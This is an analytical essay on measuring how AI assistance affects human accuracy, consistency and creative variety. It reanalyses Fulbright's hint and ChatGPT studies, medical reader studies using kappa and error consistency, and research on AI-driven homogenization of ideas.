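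| Group | Failed | Succeeded | Average attempts per puzzle | Reported accuracy gain | Accuracy gain from success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 75% | 25% | 18–22 | – | – |
| Rule | 37% | 63% | 11–16 | 100% | 152% |
| Worked example | 25% | 75% | 7–8 | 200% | 200% |

The reported 100% gain for the rule doesn't match Fulbright's own definition of accuracy. Success rose from 25% to 63%, a 152% increase. He seems to have compared the failure rates instead. People without a hint failed about twice as often as people with a rule, which gives 100%, and three times as often as people with an example, which gives 200%. The 200% figure is still correct because success also tripled, from 25% to 75%. In percentage points, the gains were 38 for the rule and 50 for the example.

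Fulbright does not give the number of participants, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The success rates would fit groups of only eight people, with two succeeding without a hint, five with the rule and six with the example. In groups that small, a gap as large as the one between no hint and the example would arise about 13% of the time even if the example made no difference, and the gap between the rule and the example would be one person. With 40 people in each group, the same rates would mean 10, 25 and 30 successes, and chance would be a poor explanation for the benefit of either hint.

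The number of attempts, which Fulbright uses to measure precision, is harder to interpret. He describes the averages as the number of attempts people made before solving a puzzle, but three quarters of those without a hint failed. If the averages cover only people who solved the puzzle, they leave out those who struggled most. If they cover everyone, someone who would have needed 60 attempts is counted as making 25 at most. The people without a hint who reached the last puzzle were also probably better solvers than average. Each of these problems would tend to make the hints look less helpful than they were.

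People given a rule as a hint made 27% to 42% fewer attempts than people without a hint, depending on the puzzle, and people given an example made 63% to 65% fewer. The 27% figure is for one of the arithmetic puzzles. Fulbright attributes this to the puzzle being a simple cipher, but the cipher was a different puzzle, so the low figure is unexplained. People without a hint also took about twice as long as those given a rule and three times as long as those given an example.

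He concludes that conceptual information, his term for the worked examples, helps most. The results suggest this, but the two kinds of hint probably also differed in how much they revealed. The rule for the number pattern was that each row depends on a specific number and one row combines the other three, so the solver still has to work out most of the solution. A completed puzzle shows a pattern the solver can copy. To separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of the amount, an experimenter would need a rule and an example that each ruled out about the same number of wrong answers.

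### ChatGPT and the same skeet problem

Fulbright and Morrison returned to the skeet problem with a real AI system. They asked 26 students for three ideas each, and this time the ideas had to be cheap, easy to carry out and close to current practice. Thirteen students used only ChatGPT 3.5, and the other thirteen used no internet resources. The researchers expected that if ChatGPT augmented the students, their ideas would be more like those of professional innovators.

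The mix of ideas hardly changed with ChatGPT. Without it, 79.5% of the ideas concerned the field and 20.5% concerned the discs, a ratio of about 3.9 to one. With it, the ratio was 3.75 to one. Students with ChatGPT also suggested teaching shooters about gun safety and the environment, which would do little or nothing about the litter. Fulbright and Morrison traced these suggestions to ChatGPT's reply to the problem. They think ChatGPT brought up safety because web pages about guns often mention it.

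They call this "negative cognitive augmentation", meaning that people do worse with an AI system than without it. The idea is useful because an experimenter who looks only for gains could miss a loss. Whether people did worse here depends on what we count.

The paper's text mentions 96 ideas, but its charts show only 86, with 39 produced without ChatGPT and 47 with it. The 39 is exactly three ideas for each of 13 students. Given the ratio of 3.75 ideas about the field to each idea about the discs, the 47 most likely consist of 30 about the field, 8 about the discs and 9 irrelevant ones. The students without ChatGPT produced 31 ideas about the field and also 8 about the discs.

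On these counts, the two groups produced almost the same number of relevant ideas, 38 and 39. Cognitive accuracy falls from 20.5% to 17% only because the irrelevant ideas make the total larger. Someone picking the best idea from a list loses little more than the time it takes to cross out nine irrelevant ones, but could be worse off if they can't tell which ideas are irrelevant.

The study is also too small to show that ChatGPT had no effect. Even if we treat the ideas as independent, the margin of error on the fall of 3.5 points is about 17 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 13. Fulbright and Morrison write that the result refutes their hypothesis. That claim is too strong, but the result does make a rise as large as the 20 points in the original hint study look unlikely.

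### Retirement advice and the choice of control group

The second task was to decide whether an imaginary professor should retire at 67 or 70. The professor wanted to stay in the same home, travel at least twice a year and not run out of money. Students received details of the professor's salary, debts, savings and health.

Fulbright and Morrison judged 8 of the 15 answers from students using ChatGPT to be of expert quality (53%), against 4 of the 10 from the control group (40%). They rightly considered this 13-point difference too small to be definitive. Its margin of error is about 40 points in either direction, and one more expert answer in the control group would have raised that group's score to 50%.

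Students in the control group could use anything on the internet except ChatGPT, and all four who gave expert answers had used an online retirement calculator. Fulbright and Morrison think that students without a calculator would have done much worse, and that ChatGPT would have looked much better by comparison. This seems likely, because an expert answer had to include an analysis of income and spending, which is what the calculators are for.

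The skeet and retirement results do not measure the same thing, because the two tasks used different control groups. The control group in the skeet task had no tools, so that comparison shows whether ChatGPT can help at all. The control group in the retirement task had a calculator, so that comparison shows whether ChatGPT adds anything for people who already have good free tools, which is closer to the choice that someone planning for retirement faces.

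The choice of tasks also made a benefit harder to find. The researchers discarded several tasks because ChatGPT answered them perfectly on the first prompt. Students would presumably have done far better with ChatGPT on those tasks, at least if they copied the answer. The model was weak on the two tasks that remained, and some of the students had never used it before. The results are evidence that ChatGPT 3.5 didn't help everyone with everything, but they don't show how much it helped with a typical task.

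### How far the models have moved

The students used ChatGPT 3.5 between about November 2023 and January 2024, when a stronger model was already available. Fulbright and Morrison cite a neurosurgery exam on which ChatGPT 3.5 scored 73.4% and GPT-4 scored 83.4%, while people averaged 72.8%. They also cite an American bar exam study in which GPT-4 beat the average test-taker by 11.3%, while GPT-3.5 did not beat people in any subject. The 2024 experiments tested inexperienced users with an early chatbot, so they provide little evidence about current systems.

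Researchers now run hint experiments on the AI models themselves. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) draws on 23,777 puzzles that people wrote for each other. In one test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 255 of the puzzles twice, once with the original hints and once without. On the 40 puzzles that had hints, removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 10.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15.0.

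Nearly all of the loss was on puzzles with two or more hints, where the scores fell by 23.5 and 26.3 points. On puzzles with a single hint, they moved by at most 4.8 points. These samples are also small, since 10.5 points on 40 puzzles is about four puzzles. The researchers could check how much the scores vary by chance using the other 215 puzzles, which had no hints to remove, so the models saw the same text both times. Overall accuracy on them moved by at most 1.4 points, even though 9 to 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong and a similar number changed from wrong to right.

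A model's own score doesn't settle how much people gain from using it, as the ChatBench mathematics results showed.

### Hints as a substitute for an AI system

Fulbright deliberately left AI out of his first two studies. He lists several things that affect how well a person does with a cog: the person's ability, the cog's ability, the quality of their exchange, and how well the person uses the information. A real system involves all of these at once, so if students do badly with a chatbot, it may have given poor advice, or they may have asked poor questions or ignored good advice. With a fixed hint, everyone in a group sees the same words, so the experimenter can study the information by itself.

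This makes simulated help well suited to testing whether examples work better than rules. In a live conversation, a chatbot might give one person a rule, another an example and a third the whole answer. Fixed hints are also easier to test again, because anyone can reuse the ten hints from 2019, whereas a company can change or withdraw a chatbot at any time.

The main drawback is that the experimenter already knows which answers count as a success and can write help that leads to them. A real system may not give such help. Fulbright tested the skeet problem with both kinds of assistance. Hints he picked to lead students to the discs raised the share of those ideas by 20 points. ChatGPT 3.5 did not raise it and led some students to gun safety instead. Both studies were small and their instructions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that good information and a real assistant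 can have quite different effects.

Fixed hints also leave out much of what people do when they use AI, such as deciding what to ask, noticing mistakes and choosing whether to trust the reply. In Fulbright's studies the hints were relevant by design, so a person who believed all of them would have done well, but believing everything a real system says can lead to errors.

The effect of a hint could be larger or smaller than the effect of a real AI system. Even well-chosen hints don't set an upper limit on what a system could achieve, because a capable system can supply the full answer, as ChatGPT 3.5 did on the tasks that Fulbright and Morrison discarded.

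A list of hints also can't attempt the problem by itself, so there is no score for the "AI" alone and an experimenter can't check for synergy. The experiment would have been identical if a teacher had handed out the same lists. It would be fairer to describe the first two studies as research on hints, with possible lessons for AI.

A compromise is to record a real model's answers and show everyone the same ones, including the mistakes. Xu and colleagues did something similar when they showed people a model's two most likely answers with explanations. People still can't ask their own questions, but they have to judge advice that might be wrong, and the researchers can score the model by itself.

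### AI alone against doctors alone

Fulbright's 2023 paper also presents two medical studies as signs of cognitive augmentation. In the first, *Man against machine* (2018), the dermatologist Holger Haenssle and colleagues compared how a neural network and 58 dermatologists judged 100 images of melanomas and harmless moles.

The dermatologists worked alone, so Fulbright could only infer that the network would have helped them. Separate scores don't show how well a doctor would do with an AI system's help. Suppose a doctor classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an AI system classifies 90 correctly. They disagree on 20 images, of which the AI is right on 15 and the doctor on 5. With the AI's help, the doctor would get 80 right by ignoring it, 90 by always following it, 95 by following it only when it is right, and 75 by following it only when it is wrong.

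ecancer's *AI surpasses dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer*, a news report on the study, lists among its limitations that doctors may not follow a network they don't trust. When researchers later gave twelve dermatologists a network's classifications, the doctors caught more melanomas but cleared about the same share of harmless moles as before. Fulbright's table would have led readers to expect gains in both.

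The table also gives the network too much credit. A network of this kind gives each image a score, and its users choose how high the score must be before they call the image a melanoma. A low threshold catches more melanomas but raises more false alarms. The two figures that Fulbright uses for the network come from different thresholds:

| | Melanomas detected (sensitivity) | Harmless moles cleared (specificity) |
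|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| Network, matched to their specificity | 95.0% | 71.3% |
| Network, matched to their sensitivity | 86.6% | 82.5% |
| Network in Fulbright's table | 95.0% | 82.5% |

The researchers matched the network to the doctors on one measure and compared them on the other. The network could detect more melanomas than the doctors at the same rate of false alarms, or raise fewer false alarms while detecting the same share of melanomas. Fulbright combined the better figure from each comparison, so the gains he calculated do not describe the network at any one setting.

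The doctors' scores also depended on the information they had. The figures in the table come from magnified images alone. Four weeks later, the same doctors saw the cases again with close-up photographs and the patient's age, sex and the position of the mole. They then detected 88.9% of melanomas and correctly identified 75.7% of harmless moles, though the rise in melanomas detected could be due to chance. Doctors normally have this extra information, so these scores are a more realistic baseline. The network still did better using only the magnified images.

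Fulbright's other example is even further from a test of augmentation. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 whose results could be fully analysed, the system detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, its estimated sensitivity was 87.2% and its estimated specificity was 90.7%.

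Fulbright compares these results with "goals" of 85% and 82.5%, which he describes as what people expect of human doctors. The trial's researchers had set these figures in advance as targets for the software and discussed them with the US Food and Drug Administration. No doctor in the trial scored 85%. The 2.6% accuracy gain he reports is therefore how far the system exceeded a regulatory target.

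Fulbright's result depends heavily on the choice of baseline, and using scores for actual doctors would have changed it greatly. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Compared with those figures, the system's 87.2% would be an accuracy gain of 19% to 164%. These gains are no better than Fulbright's as a measure of augmentation, because the patients were different and the doctors again worked without AI.

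The system's makers designed it to replace a specialist's reading of the images, so there is no specialist whose performance it could improve. Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures after four hours of training, and the software decided whether the patient needed a referral. Developers still test such systems by comparing them with experts. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compared another system with a panel of experts in three trials with more than 1,200 patients. That comparison is right for software that will work alone, but to learn whether AI improves a doctor's diagnoses, researchers have to give the doctor the AI's output and score the doctor's decisions.

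## Consistency as a separate quantity

Consistency is how alike the answers to the same problem are, whether one person answers it several times or several people answer it once each. An AI system can make answers more alike without making more of them correct, so an experimenter has to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

Suppose two large groups answer a question with five options, and 60% of each group choose the right one. In Group A, everyone else chooses the same wrong option. In Group B, the wrong answers spread evenly over the four wrong options, so each attracts 10% of the group. The probability that two random members of a group give the same answer is

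$$\text{Group A: } 0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52, \qquad \text{Group B: } 0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.40.$$

Both groups have the same accuracy. They also have the same cognitive precision under Fulbright's original method, because the method uses only the share of misses. An AI system that made Group B answer like Group A would make people more consistent without making anyone better at answering the question.

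Accuracy limits how much consistency can vary. If a share $a$ of the group is right, the probability of agreement lies between $a^2$, when no two wrong answers match, and $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, when all of them do. The range is 0.01 to 0.82 at 10% accuracy, 0.36 to 0.52 at 60%, and only 0.9025 to 0.905 at 95%, where measuring consistency adds almost no information beyond accuracy. Consistency is therefore most informative about hard problems, where many people are wrong and may or may not give the same wrong answer.

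### Bias and noise

For numerical estimates, there is an exact formula for how consistency contributes to error. Bias is the average error. Each person's error equals the bias $b$ plus that person's deviation $d$ from the average error, so the squared error is $b^2 + 2bd + d^2$. The deviations average zero, so the middle term vanishes when we average over everyone:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

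Suppose five people estimate how many days a building job will take, and it takes 100. They say 104, 108, 110, 112 and 116. The average is 110, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. The variance is 16, and the mean squared error is 116. If an AI system led everyone to say 110, the variance would fall to zero and the mean squared error to 100. If it led everyone to say 112, they would be just as consistent, but the error would rise to 144.

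The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the book *Noise* (2021) with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses "noise" for the variability of errors. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he told Nesterak that he became interested in it after seeing how much insurance underwriters differed when they judged the same thing. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates bias and noise with shots at a target, much as Fulbright's diagram does for accuracy and precision. Here the formula matches the picture, because it has separate terms for bias and noise.

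Reducing noise always lowers the squared error of numerical estimates if the average stays the same, but it can lower accuracy when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose an AI system leads everyone to choose whichever option was already the most popular. Accuracy rises to 100% on a question that 60% of people get right, but falls to zero on a question where 60% choose the same wrong option.

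Noise has several sources, which Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, describe for radiation oncology. Doctors in this field outline a tumour on a scan before treating it. Level noise is a consistent difference between people, such as one doctor who always draws larger outlines than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Together they make up system noise:

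$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2.$$

Here are some invented tumour volumes, in cubic centimetres:

| | Tumour 1 | Tumour 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 32 | 54 | 43 |
| Doctor B | 28 | 46 | 37 |

On tumour 1, each doctor is 2 away from their average, and on tumour 2 each is 4 away. The average of the squares, 4 and 16, is 10, which is the squared system noise. The doctors' overall averages are each 3 away from 40, so the squared level noise is 9. The remaining 1 is squared pattern noise, which arises because Doctor A's outline is larger than the other doctor's by 4 on tumour 1 but by 8 on tumour 2.

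A fixed correction, such as shrinking all of Doctor A's outlines and enlarging all of Doctor B's, could remove level noise but not pattern noise. Wahid and colleagues think software that draws the outlines automatically is a promising way to reduce noise, but warn that relying on it too much could introduce new biases.

### Repeatability within a person

People also disagree with themselves. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Kahneman and colleagues call this occasion noise, and it can come from tiredness or time pressure. Wahid and colleagues treat it as part of pattern noise. In the table of tumour volumes, occasion noise is indistinguishable from a lasting difference between the doctors, because each doctor outlined each tumour only once.

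Repeatability is how often a person gives the same answer to the same problem, which differs from agreement between people. Suppose Doctor A would flag a certain scan on 90% of days and Doctor B on 30%. Two readings by Doctor A match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and two by Doctor B with probability $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$. A reading by Doctor A matches a reading by Doctor B with probability $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.34$.

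The average repeatability here is 0.70, which is 0.36 more than the agreement between the doctors. If the doctors flag the scan with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and work independently, this gap is always $(p-q)^2$, which can't be negative. So two people can't agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with themselves. If doctors using an AI system still disagree, they may differ from one another, or each may be inconsistent across readings. Only repeated readings by the same person can separate these two causes.

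### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two people give the same answer. It can look high when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce if each person used each answer as often as they actually did:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

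Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 scans:

| | Doctor B: disease | Doctor B: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: disease | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Doctor A: healthy | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two doctors agree on 80 of the 100 scans, so $p_o$ is 0.80. Each calls 30% of scans diseased, so by chance they would both say "disease" on 9% of scans and both say "healthy" on 49%. That makes $p_e$ 0.58, and kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52.

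Now suppose each doctor flags 10 scans, but never the same ones. They still agree on 80 scans, all of which they both call healthy. Chance agreement is now 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11.

When the answers have an order, such as grades of disease, a weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two people. For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between cases. Kendall's tau-b measures how similarly two people rank cases and runs from −1 to 1.

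These coefficients can differ widely on the same data. Lei, Gaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, asked doctors to score how clean the bowel looked in videos from a swallowed camera. On one scoring system, Fleiss' kappa was 0.27, which the researchers call fair, and the intraclass correlation was 0.90, which they call excellent. Fleiss' kappa counts any two different scores as a complete disagreement, whereas the intraclass correlation penalizes small differences less than large ones. It therefore makes sense to compare consistency with and without AI using the same coefficient, but not using different ones.

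### When doctors use AI

In a reader study, several doctors judge the same cases with and without an AI system, so researchers can see whether their judgments become more alike. Four studies show how much the answer can vary:

- Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, had 13 American physicians look for abnormalities in 750 images. The physicians read every image once alone and once with AI, at least 28 days apart.
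- Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists to grade 115 slides of throat tissue on a four-step scale from normal to invasive cancer. Chance decided whether each pathologist began with or without AI, and at least two weeks separated the sessions.
- Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, gave five doctors 82 X-rays of young children. Everyone worked alone first and used AI four weeks later.
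- Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, asked six readers to score scans from 100 patients. They scored each scan alone and then again immediately after seeing the AI's output.

| Task | Measure of agreement between readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound | Kendall's tau-b | 0.26 | 0.72 |
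| Throat biopsies | Weighted kappa, averaged over pairs | 0.616 | 0.736 |
| Children's hip fractures | Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Prostate MRI | Fleiss' kappa | 0.584 | 0.573 |

Chance does not easily explain the rise in the ultrasound study, where the 95% range for tau-b was 0.11 to 0.46 without AI and 0.59 to 0.83 with it. The abstract reports these results as 26% and 72% agreement, but tau-b is a correlation, not the share of images on which the physicians agreed. The physicians also became more accurate with AI, detecting 88.5% of the abnormal findings instead of 54.2% and correctly clearing 87.9% of the normal ones instead of 80.7%.

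Part of this improvement may have come from a reminder of what to look for. The researchers counted only eight kinds of finding and didn't tell the physicians which ones. Without AI, the physicians had to report whatever they noticed, whereas with it, the screen showed the relevant findings for each image and the AI's verdict on them. A third condition, with the list of findings but no verdicts, would show how much of the improvement came from the list alone. Some of the authors work for Sonio, which makes the software.

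With AI, the pathologists in the throat study increased their agreement with one another more than their agreement with the reference diagnoses, which two other experts had settled. Kappa between the pathologists rose by 0.12, while their average kappa with the reference rose by less than half as much, from about 0.675 to 0.73. The lowest individual kappa with the reference rose from 0.576 to 0.698, and the highest rose from 0.742 to 0.767.

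Some of the extra agreement between the pathologists comes from their improved accuracy, because people who are right more often also agree more often. If two answers are equally common and readers' errors are unrelated, the kappa between two equally accurate readers is the square of each reader's kappa with the reference. This is only a rough guide for a four-step scale, but it implies that a rise from 0.675 to 0.73 in kappa with the reference would raise the kappa between readers by about 0.08. The observed rise was larger, which suggests that the AI also led the pathologists to agree on some wrong answers.

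Each hip X-ray was read as either fracture or no fracture, so a more exact check is possible. The abstract reports the rise in kappa for the junior readers, but the methods and results sections give it for all five doctors. When the published counts of detected fractures and correctly cleared hips are added up, the five doctors were right 79% of the time alone and 85% with AI. Nearly all of the gain came from the three less experienced doctors.

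Given each doctor's detection and clearance rates, Fleiss' kappa would have risen from about 0.29 without AI to about 0.45 with it if their errors were otherwise unrelated. The actual values were higher in both conditions, probably because some X-rays are hard for everyone. But kappa rose by 0.12, no more than the predicted 0.16, so greater accuracy is enough to explain the rise, and there is no sign that the AI made these doctors share more mistakes. With 82 X-rays, the study could easily have missed a small effect of that kind. The doctors also always used AI second, so practice may have helped.

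The prostate study could hardly have found a large change in agreement, because the readers changed only 35 of their 600 scores after seeing the AI's output. They had given each score only moments before, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Ponsiglione and colleagues mention an earlier study of the same software that left a gap between the two sessions, and there kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.36. Accuracy didn't improve in the newer study either. Readers downgraded 15 scores from suspicious to a lower category, and five of those belonged to patients with significant cancer.

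Ponsiglione and colleagues also report "intra-reader agreement" above 0.95. This figure compares each reader's score without AI to the same reader's score with AI a moment later, so it mainly reflects how rarely readers changed their minds. Lei and colleagues' "intraobserver" figures also compare unaided with aided readings, although their readers waited at least eight weeks between the two. Neither study had anyone read the same case twice under the same conditions, so neither can show whether AI makes a doctor's readings more repeatable.

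AI help can also make readers agree less. In Lei and colleagues' study of 25 bowel videos, Fleiss' kappa fell from 0.27 without AI to 0.14 with it. Experienced readers kept a kappa of 0.41 with AI, while less experienced readers had 0.15. The two conditions differed in more than the AI's advice. The doctors watched the whole video without AI, but with it they saw the six dirtiest frames the software had found in each section of the bowel and could look at a few neighbouring frames. They gave scores about 1.5 points lower with AI on a nine-point scale, and may have disagreed about how much a few bad frames should count against a section.

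Other results lie between these extremes. In *Enhancing knee MRI bone marrow lesion detection with artificial intelligence*, the intraclass correlation among three readers rose from 0.73 to 0.89, about the same as the 0.88 between two experts. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports that kappa rose by 0.03 to 0.06 among doctors in Singapore at each of three levels of experience, but each rise could be due to chance.

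### Agreeing on the same mistake

If several people consult the same AI system and it is wrong, they may all make its mistake. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues looked for this on the 39 slides that showed invasive cancer. Eight pathologists read each slide with and without AI, giving 312 readings in each condition. They missed the cancer about 54 times without AI and 35 times with it, but 19 of those 35 misses were on just six slides that the software had also got wrong.

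The pathologists had diagnosed five of those 19 correctly when they worked alone, and these are the clearest cases of the AI turning a right answer into a wrong one. They had presumably missed the other 14 without its help too. On the same six slides, they still found the cancer in 29 of 48 readings, so they overruled the software more often than they repeated its error. The software had marked all six predictions as low-confidence, but the less experienced pathologists seem to have taken little notice. Following wrong advice affects consistency by concentrating errors on the same cases.

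This matters when a hospital relies on a second opinion. With AI, a pathologist missed the cancer in about 40% of readings of the six slides and about 6% of readings of the other 33. If two pathologists read each slide independently at these rates, both would miss the cancer on about 2.7% of slides. If the same number of misses were spread evenly over all 39 slides, both would miss it on only 1.3%. The AI didn't cause all of this clustering, because several of the six slides had crushed tissue or badly angled cuts that would make them hard for anyone to read.

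Researchers can measure shared errors by applying kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong, instead of to the answers themselves. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses this measure, called error consistency, to compare people with image-recognition systems.

*Beyond accuracy* also cautions that the measure corrects for accuracy but isn't fully independent of it. The correction is necessary because accurate people often agree simply because both are right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and whose errors are unrelated; they are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items.

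Suppose two people each get 80 of 100 questions right. If their errors are unrelated, we would expect them both to be wrong on about 4 questions and both right on 64, a total of 68. Then they start using the same AI system. They still get 80 right each, but now they are both wrong on 12 questions and both right on 72, a total of 84. Error consistency has risen from 0 to

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5,$$

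although neither person's accuracy has changed. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) offers a useful way to read this number. If one party copies the other's answer some of the time and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy, kappa equals the share of the time that they copy. A value of 0.5 is what we would see if one person copied half of the other's answers. The measure breaks down at the top of the scale: if one of the two makes no errors, kappa is zero however well the other does, and if neither makes any, it is undefined.

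Shared errors can leave a group worse off even when every member improves. Suppose three people are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with unrelated errors, and decide by majority vote. The majority is right with probability

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84.$$

Now suppose all three people adopt the answers of an AI system that is right 80% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises by five percentage points, but the accuracy of their vote falls to 80%, because all three give the same answer. An experiment that scored only individuals would show an improvement and miss this decline.

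*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, notes that researchers have long known that correlated errors weaken the judgment of crowds. Even seeing other people's predictions can narrow the range of opinion. The paper describes AI as a new form of this influence, since many people can privately consult the same seemingly authoritative source and may then believe they reached the same conclusion independently.

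Counting shared errors can overstate how many the AI caused, because people would have made some of them without it. In the ultrasound study, the AI disagreed with the reference in 12% of cases. The physicians also missed 70% of the findings it missed and accepted about three quarters of its false alarms. But without AI they detected only 54% of abnormal findings, so they would have missed many of the same findings anyway. To separate errors that the AI caused from errors that it failed to prevent, researchers need each person's unaided answer to the same case, which Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues had.

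People can also agree more with each other without always deferring to the AI. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested AI help for radiologists reading X-rays of children with brittle bones. With the AI's help, agreement between radiologists on each examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74. Five or more radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them. So the radiologists could recognise many of the AI's errors, although the count leaves out the errors that most of them accepted.

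### When likeness is a loss

A patient has one diagnosis, so it is usually good if doctors agree on it. But higher consistency can be a drawback when people want a varied selection, such as a publisher choosing stories or a company looking for product ideas, because ten versions of one good idea may be worth little more than a single version.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to have no AI help, the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Most writers with the option used it. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

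The evaluators rated stories 5.4% higher for novelty when the writers had access to one AI idea, and 8.1% higher when they had access to up to five. Ratings for usefulness, which included how publishable the story seemed, rose by 3.7% and 9.0% respectively. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test that asks for ten words as different from each other as possible, while high scorers gained little.

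To measure how alike the stories were, Doshi and Hauser converted each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which they multiplied by 100. They compared each story with the average of all the other stories in its condition. Similarity was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five.

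The increases are less than one point out of 100, but short stories for the same readers are bound to score as fairly similar to one another. Among people working alone, the similarity scores covered a range of only 8.1 points, and the increases are 11% and 9% of that range. The range is an unreliable basis for comparison because it depends on the two most extreme stories. The direction of the effect is clearer than its practical importance, and the study can't show whether a reader would notice it.

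Stories by people with access to AI were also more similar to the AI's ideas. Stories by people working alone had an average similarity of 82.9 to a random AI idea on the same topic, and stories by people with access to AI scored about 4 points higher. But if a writer had requested an idea, Doshi and Hauser compared the story with the idea that writer had seen, so some of the difference must reflect people using the plot in front of them, as intended. Using the ideas reduces variety only if the ideas resemble each other.

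A story can seem novel even when it resembles many others in the full set. An evaluator who reads six stories may find an AI-inspired plot fresh without knowing that many other writers received something similar. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments and found the same contrast. People using AI produced more creative work than people without it (Hedges' g = 0.27, 95% range 0.02 to 0.53), but their ideas were less diverse (g = −0.86, 95% range −1.33 to −0.40).

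Each effect size depends on the spread of its own scores, so these numbers don't mean that the loss of variety is three times as large as the gain in creativity. If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.86 means that a typical piece of work produced with AI is less distinctive than about 80% of the work people produce alone.

There is also much less evidence on variety, with six effects from four studies and 1,017 participants, compared with 21 effects and 2,798 participants for creativity. One of the four studies appears to compare people's stories with stories that language models wrote alone, which doesn't show what happens when people use a model. The result doesn't depend on that study, since removing any one of the six effects leaves g between −0.66 and −0.95. But the effects vary widely, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.56 between settings, so some ways of using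 AI may reduce variety only slightly or not at all.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes further experiments with similar results. In one, ideas that people generated with ChatGPT were more clustered in meaning than those generated without it. In another set of studies, each human-written essay added two to eight times as much to the collection's variety as an essay by GPT-4. That comparison is between human and AI authors, so it probably overstates the loss of variety when people write essays themselves with AI help.

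The loss of variety may depend on how people receive AI help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 story plots from ten AI personas, which are instructions that make a model write as a particular kind of character. It concludes that the loss may come from giving everyone the same kind of AI help, and that designers can build variety in. According to *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), earlier experiments covered only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users, so they mostly show that AI can reduce variety and give less evidence about which designs would preserve it.

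## Improving on the human and beating both

An AI system can augment people, meaning they do better with it than alone, without the combination reaching synergy, meaning it beats both the people and the system alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses a study in which radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans. The radiologists were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with an AI system. The system alone was right 80% of the time.

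Let $P_H$ be the person's score alone, $P_{AI}$ the AI's score alone, and $P_T$ their score together. The two tests are then

$$\text{augmentation: } P_T > P_H, \qquad \text{synergy: } P_T > \max(P_H, P_{AI}).$$

With the AI's help, the radiologists score one percentage point higher than they do alone, which is augmentation, but three points lower than the AI alone, so there is no synergy. The two tests can give different results only when the AI is better than the person. If the person is better, the maximum is $P_H$, so any augmentation is also synergy.

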